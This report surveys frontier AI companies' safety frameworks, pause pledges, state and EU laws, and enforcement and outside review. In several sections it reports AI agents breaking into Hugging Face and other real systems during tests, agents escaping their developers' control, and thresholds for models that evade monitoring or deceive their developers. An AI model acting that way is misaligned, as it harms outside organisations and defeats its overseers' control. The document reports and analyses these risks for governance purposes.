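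Publishing a framework is only part of what the companies promised in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, meaning that most of the policies, processes and safeguards in them are in operation. It lists OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to a survey, and the institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

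### Who promises to stop?

In December 2025, six of the twelve companies had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development, and Cohere had no conditions for halting either.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. That leaves Microsoft and G42 from the group of six, and Microsoft's promise is now the clearest of any large developer's.

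#### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, until methods for reducing that risk have improved enough. OpenAI has a separate legal document with the same title.

Microsoft begins with a screening test that takes few resources. Staff measure a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, during and after the first stage of training, after later training, and before deployment. They repeat the screening at least every six months. The screening uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes could not reveal further progress.

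If a model shows frontier abilities in the screening, Microsoft staff assess it more deeply and rate it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. If a rating is high or critical, the company must add safeguards that lower it to medium or low before release. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. The screening works like an alert threshold, but it measures general ability, so it can't show how close a model is to any particular danger.

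A model reaches the high rating for automated AI research if it can do several days' worth of general work on its own, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. It reaches the critical rating if it can automate the whole research process at a fraction of the human cost.

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in February 2026 but has not yet set thresholds for either, so its promise to pause has little practical effect in these two areas. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds beyond the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. As those models improve, the same ability in a Microsoft model could get a lower rating.

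#### Meta

Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In the previous version, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, does not contain that phrase, and its heading for a critical model is "Develop with Mitigations".

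The change may matter less than it seems, because Meta still says it will continue developing a critical model only if validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If it cannot meet this condition, it has to stop. But in its summary table Meta requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which leaves more room for interpretation. It also promises tighter control of a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

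Other changes make the new version stricter. Meta used to define its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It now mostly asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, a test that more models should meet. Meta also now compares a model's danger with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer treat its own model as harmless because a competitor's is equally dangerous.

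Loss of control is a new category as well. Meta found it unrealistic to list every catastrophe that could follow, so it concentrates on the loss of the means of control. In one threshold scenario, AI development accelerates until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. In another, a model disables or evades the systems that monitor it.

Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta specifies who is responsible. Its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve a release. Meta also promises a preparedness report with each release, and says it will regularly assess the risks of internal use and give authorities a summary "as appropriate".

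#### Amazon

Amazon promises not to release a model that has reached one of its thresholds until suitable safeguards are in place. The testing team reports the result to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Amazon's framework has no comparable rule for stopping development.

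Withholding a model from release works reasonably well for two of Amazon's thresholds, which concern help with weapons and cyberattacks. Outsiders can't as easily misuse a model kept inside the company unless someone steals it, and Amazon promises security measures for such a model. The approach makes much less sense for the third threshold, a model that can fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models. Amazon could do all of that research without releasing anything, so the most important decision would be whether to use the model internally.

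#### xAI, NVIDIA and the smaller publishers

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, turned its draft into a full framework on 20 August 2025, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). It covers malicious use and loss of control, and unlike most companies it relies heavily on numerical benchmarks.

METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. They probably applied different standards, since METR's count includes companies that, like xAI, write only that they "may" halt. The institute also includes xAI among the companies that expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so there may be a newer version of xAI's framework.

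The chipmaker NVIDIA assigns models to risk categories instead of setting capability thresholds. According to METR, the category depends on a model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. NVIDIA has conditions for halting development, but without thresholds it is hard to predict when they would apply. Its list of dangers includes weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale unlawful discrimination.

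The other four plans come from companies with much smaller roles at the frontier. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, described dangerous levels of ability in its policy and promised to develop detailed tests for them before deploying a frontier coding model. G42's thresholds cover biological threats and cyberattacks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, addresses misuse and loss of control. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, deals with more ordinary harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, so its framework offers little guidance on a model that could cause a catastrophe.

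### Who has no public plan?

IBM and Samsung had published partial documents, and METR found six other signatories that had published nothing by December 2025. The six were Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI in China, Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

Having no public plan does not necessarily mean having no plan at all. The evidence about internal arrangements differs a lot between companies.

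| What is known | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| A partial or related document is public | IBM, Samsung |
| Some internal safety arrangements, but no published framework | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |
| A promise in Seoul to publish a framework, with no sign of one | Mistral, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute |
| No promise in Seoul and no known plan | DeepSeek |

The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing the risks of internal use. Alibaba Cloud divides its safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. These arrangements could help in an emergency, but outsiders can't tell from them which abilities would trigger a response or whether either company would delay a release.

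Mistral is the clearest case of a leading Western developer failing to publish a promised plan. It signed the Seoul commitments, and later the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but still had no public framework in June 2026. The institute's reviewers also criticised its leaders for playing down, and sometimes dismissing, the risks of frontier AI. Mistral ranked last overall of the nine companies.

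### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025, compared with 12 of the other 17 signatories. Z.ai, one of the three, still had not published one in June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published one either, but they never signed the commitments and so have not broken them.

According to the Future of Life Institute, a mixture of national laws, local regulations, voluntary technical standards and policy guidance shapes what Chinese companies do and disclose. The institute explained these rules to its reviewers so that they would not judge the companies only by the Western practice of publishing voluntary policies. It still recommends that all three Chinese companies in its index publish full frameworks. Its reviewers said that relying entirely on government guidance as a strategy for highly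 advanced AI was "complete passivity".

That criticism seems fair about thresholds, because a company usually knows before the government does what its newest model can do. But a company's leaders may be concerned about the risks even if it has no document. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. No one from the leadership of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Z.ai was also the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey.

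In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments are general and do not replace a company's own plan for a particular model.

A closer equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published in July 2025. It distinguishes "red lines", which mark intolerable risks, from "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, like alert thresholds. METR's count of companies excludes the laboratory because it is a state-backed research institute, but it trains its own models and so counts as a Chinese developer that has written down such thresholds.

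*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using safety frameworks in China's emergency planning. The country's emergency system has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), and the authorities have begun to extend it to AI. The paper argues that safety frameworks fit the first two phases, where concrete measures for AI are still being developed. Companies would test models for dangerous abilities before release and prepare stronger safeguards for each level of risk.

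The proposal suits a country where companies already look to the government for instructions. It could also cover developers such as DeepSeek that have made no international promise to publish a plan. But their plans might still not be public, because a company can give an emergency plan to the authorities without publishing it.

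## What does the law require companies to write down and publish?

In China, a company might show its plan to the authorities without publishing it, and the European Union's rules work largely the same way. California, New York and Illinois, however, have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

A law can require a company to have a plan, publish it, follow it, or make it good enough to prevent serious harm. A company can meet the first three requirements with a bad plan, such as one that sets its thresholds dangerously high. California requires a company to have a plan, publish it and follow it, but leaves the quality mostly to the company. The European Union comes closer to requiring a good plan, but the public may see only a summary of it.

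### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law's text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a framework if it has trained or started training such a model and its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

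A company with less revenue does not need a framework, however capable its model is. The framework also needs to cover only models above the computing limit, so a company that trains more efficiently could build a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

The framework has to deal with catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

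- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This standard is far lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. SB 53's list of harms does not include automated AI research, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it. Under the law, it matters only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

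California law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" a broad set of ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights and risks from internal use. The list leaves out many of the things staff would need on the day of an alert.

| What a useful plan contains | What SB 53 requires |
| --- | --- |
| A capability threshold that someone can test for | A description of how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, which it chooses itself |
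| An alert threshold | Nothing, though the company may use several tiers |
| A testing schedule | No fixed schedule |
| The name or post of the person who decides | A description of internal governance |
| Actions for training, internal use and release | A description of how the company applies safeguards, and how it reviews them when deciding on release or extensive internal use |
| A default if safeguards are late | Nothing |
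| Conditions for resuming | Nothing |
| Who must hear about it, and how soon | Deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but none for reporting that a model has crossed a threshold |
| A rule for amending the plan | A description of what triggers an update; the company must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days |

California's amendment rule would have exposed some of the unexplained changes companies made in 2025. But it lets a company change its plan first and explain later, whereas METR's template requires approval in advance.

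The main difference between SB 53 and the Seoul commitments is the duty to follow the plan. If a large developer breaks its framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that defence doesn't cover breaking the framework.

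This gives companies a reason to promise less, and SB 53 has no rule against vague promises. A company that writes "we may halt development" instead of "we will halt development" is much less likely to be penalized for breaking its promise.

Companies may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 does not require them to routinely send the unredacted framework to the state.

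Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public records law, though from 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

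The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report that its AI agent broke into another company's systems.

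Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its plan, so SB 53 also protects staff who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General that it has violated the law. Large developers must let them report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on any investigation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it much closer to California's SB 53. They adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

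New York's law, like California's, requires companies to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a new specialised office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law and share enforcement with the Attorney General. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

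Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same $500 million revenue test but also requires an annual audit by an independent organisation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move beyond relying only on documents that the developers write themselves.

The audits begin in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of the framework duty too. That delay may make little difference, since a company large enough to be covered will usually already need a framework under California law. The firm argues that the three similar laws have in effect created a national standard, because leading developers operate across the country.

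Illinois will require companies to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Companies must publish a redacted version and send copies to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The agency will also receive regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

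Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the new requirement a compliance audit. An auditor could find that a company ignored its own testing schedule, which outsiders would struggle to discover. But a company whose threshold is too high to catch anything could pass such an audit every year.

### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks from their development and use, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act itself does not require them to write a safety framework.

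That requirement comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies with the Act in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

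The chapter is much more specific than SB 53. A signatory's framework must define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the company's model has not yet reached. It must describe which safeguards each tier would require, when the company expects to reach the next tier, who is responsible for the risks, and when to run lighter tests between full evaluations. The company must also allow a safety margin for weak tests and other uncertainties. Together, these provisions serve much of the purpose of an alert threshold.

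Signatories also agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model before continuing. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. This comes closer than SB 53 to requiring companies to have a good plan.

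Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make safeguards less effective. So the fact that Mistral has not published a framework does not by itself show that it has broken the code, although it promised in Seoul to publish one.

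The penalties are also much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. The fines are for violating the AI Act, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework can be fined only if the breach shows that it failed in one of its duties under the Act.

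South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks, set up a system for managing safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act does not require them to publish a safety framework or name capability thresholds.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
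| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Same test | Same revenue test | Signatories of the code with a model that poses systemic risk |
| Thresholds and responses | The company describes its own | Similar to California | Similar to California | Measurable tiers, with safeguards for each |
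| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| What companies may withhold | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, with an explanation | Similar to California | Similar to California; audit reports may also be redacted | Nothing from the AI Office |
| Who checks that companies follow it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and a new state office | An independent auditor and the Attorney General | The AI Office |
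| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

### How companies comply

To comply, a company can use its existing safety framework or write a separate document for the regulators. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. So did Anthropic, which published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

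SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of harm for a catastrophe than the companies' own definitions do, and it covers risks that a company's policy may treat differently. For instance, SB 53 covers cyberattacks, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold specifically for them, so Anthropic addresses them in its compliance document.

But separate documents also let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the text it must legally follow. If the compliance document is the company's "frontier AI framework" under SB 53, the company could abandon a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without paying the penalty for breaking its framework.

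The voluntary policy still has some legal force, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company that advertised a safeguard it did not use could violate this rule even if its compliance document never mentioned the safeguard.

In California, a large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can meet these requirements in a system card.

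### Has anyone enforced a written framework?

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required.

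OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

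The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. This seems right even if OpenAI's reading was the one it had always intended, because a company that explains an unclear rule only when it applies to its own product is in effect judging its own compliance. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

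California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

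On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state mainly argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

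Written promises are secondary in the case. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A court could find OpenAI's statements deceptive without deciding whether the company broke its published framework. It could also find that the testing was a public nuisance even if OpenAI had followed all its policies.

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the American broadcaster NPR in a statement that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also pointed to the technical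 and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe up to $400,000 in total, though the court could count violations quite differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a sum of that size. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

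Four days before the state's suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, and these groups also relied on the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want the court to halt further development. The groups are challenging the quality of the companies' plans, which SB 53 barely regulates, so a ruling in their favour would go well beyond what the legislature required.

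#### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission had officially only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had asked about the incidents in which both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and whether any of those organisations were in the EU.

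The Commission's possible case concerns how the companies assessed risk during internal research. It does not seem to depend on whether they had a written framework. But both companies signed the code, and the Commission could compare what they did with what they had promised.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, which supports applying the exemption. But the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development, and that duty would mean little if it began only at release. The answer will affect how much European law can do about internal deployment and testing.

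### Attempts to override the state laws

Companies could avoid the state laws if Congress replaced them with a weaker federal one. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

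In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order could not repeal those laws by itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following year.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can also let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents, but those companies must still publish a framework. After the summer's incidents, the White House organised an agreement on responsible development, which the major AI companies have signed. KPBS noted that the agreement is not binding.

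## What stays private in these plans, and does it matter?

Even the state laws let companies black out parts of the frameworks they publish, and in Europe they are allowed to publish only a summary. A framework on a company's website may therefore be only an outline of the full plan.

| Degree of disclosure | Example | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public in full | OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's conduct against the whole text, as far as they can see the conduct |
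| Public with redactions | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports | The visible parts |
| Full text for a regulator or reviewer, less for the public | Frameworks under the EU code of practice; some of Anthropic's risk assessments | What the regulator or reviewer tells them |
| Internal only | Google DeepMind's assignment of responsibilities for its framework | Only that the company says it exists |
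| No plan | No confirmed case, though DeepSeek has no known plan | Nothing |

Anthropic has shown full texts to METR several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could comment on the redactions as well as the content. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used a version that included five passages missing from the public one.

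Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has an internal plan or none. DeepSeek, for instance, could have a detailed plan that it has never mentioned. Internal documents tend to become known only when a company chooses to release them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy but did not post the update publicly until 24 March.

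### What companies leave out of a public framework

Frameworks often omit the exact test scores that would trigger a response. OpenAI's framework refers to cut-offs chosen in advance but does not list them, and Google DeepMind's does not specify where its alert thresholds are set. OpenAI published some of its biology cut-offs in the system card for Astra. But when a cut-off first appears alongside the result, readers can't tell whether the company chose it before or after the test.

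Companies also keep security details private. Anthropic kept the security part of its 2024 outline general to avoid weakening its defences. Readers learned, for example, that staff would need a hardware device and a stated reason to access the model weights, but not how the company would set up these controls.

Companies usually don't publish their instructions for the day of an alert either. These would cover whom on-call staff should phone, who can cut off a model, and how long staff may wait for an answer. OpenAI's public framework, for example, did not explain what staff should do about a security alert like the one on 27 June.

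Results for models used only internally are the hardest to find, because companies usually publish test results when they release a model. In a reply quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a partial exception to the usual practice because it covers an unreleased model called Model 2.

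An estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards put recent progress at about 1.7 times the earlier pace. Adding more recent internal models raised the figure to about 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace has doubled, so leaving out internal models could make the company look further from that threshold.

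METR has made some information about internal use public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR said the report notes any redactions that were important to its conclusions.

### Anthropic's rules on redaction and outside review

Anthropic may redact a risk report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy, and it says there may be other reasons. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists. It also tries to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many will be very general.

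Anthropic's policy previously promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular security clearance. The same revision requires only that at least 200 employees receive it, and gives the rest of the regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company.

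As part of the check on redactions, Anthropic relies on these employees to object if the public version leaves out something important. It would be hard to hide a serious problem from 200 people. But the policy doesn't specify how the company chooses them, and 200 people will be a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

Outside review is compulsory only if a risk report meets two conditions:

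- Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated research.
- The redactions are so important that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.

The second condition is met if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks it is. The trust can also request a review at any time, but the result may stay private.

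When a review is compulsory, the reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company may withhold passages from the reviewer only for legal reasons. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve them. They assess whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any relate to points where they disagree with the report. They can publish anything except confidential information. But Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, so there may be no reviewer who sees all of it.

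In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund object that the conditions for compulsory review are narrow and that Anthropic still decides what to redact. Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. In April 2026, after they wrote this, the trust gained the power to request reviews, which answers part of their objection. The policy also requires a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

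### What METR found in the full reports

Anthropic has let METR review its reports even when its policy didn't require a review. METR (2026) found in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt instead with the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe. The reviewers read the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and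 were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also included examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These redactions did not change the overall verdict. Redactions like these will matter more as models improve, because a company that can no longer argue that its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe will have to rely more on its monitoring.

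Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say the company made no redactions, and that its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Reviewers may still write more cautiously when they know a company can block publication. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could not check that report against the underlying records.

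METR had much more access for its next review. Its staff worked on an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with data on training, internal models and the effects of AI on research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk was low. But METR said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold" by 15 July, apparently meaning the threshold for automated research.

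Outsiders can't easily settle that question. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration. Those findings are very close to Anthropic's doubling test, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

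Yet Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance, according to a German version of METR's report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

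The dispute also affects whether an outside review is required. Anthropic's policy does not require one as long as Anthropic concludes that its models have not crossed the threshold, even if METR disagrees and the report is heavily redacted. The trust could still request a review.

Preparing to give outsiders access can also uncover problems before their review starts. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, the company found a set of records it had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

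### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers need employees who can explain the material under review and tell them what else to ask for. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

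The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

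According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called their conduct a breach of trust and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. According to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company did not publicly explain what else they had done.

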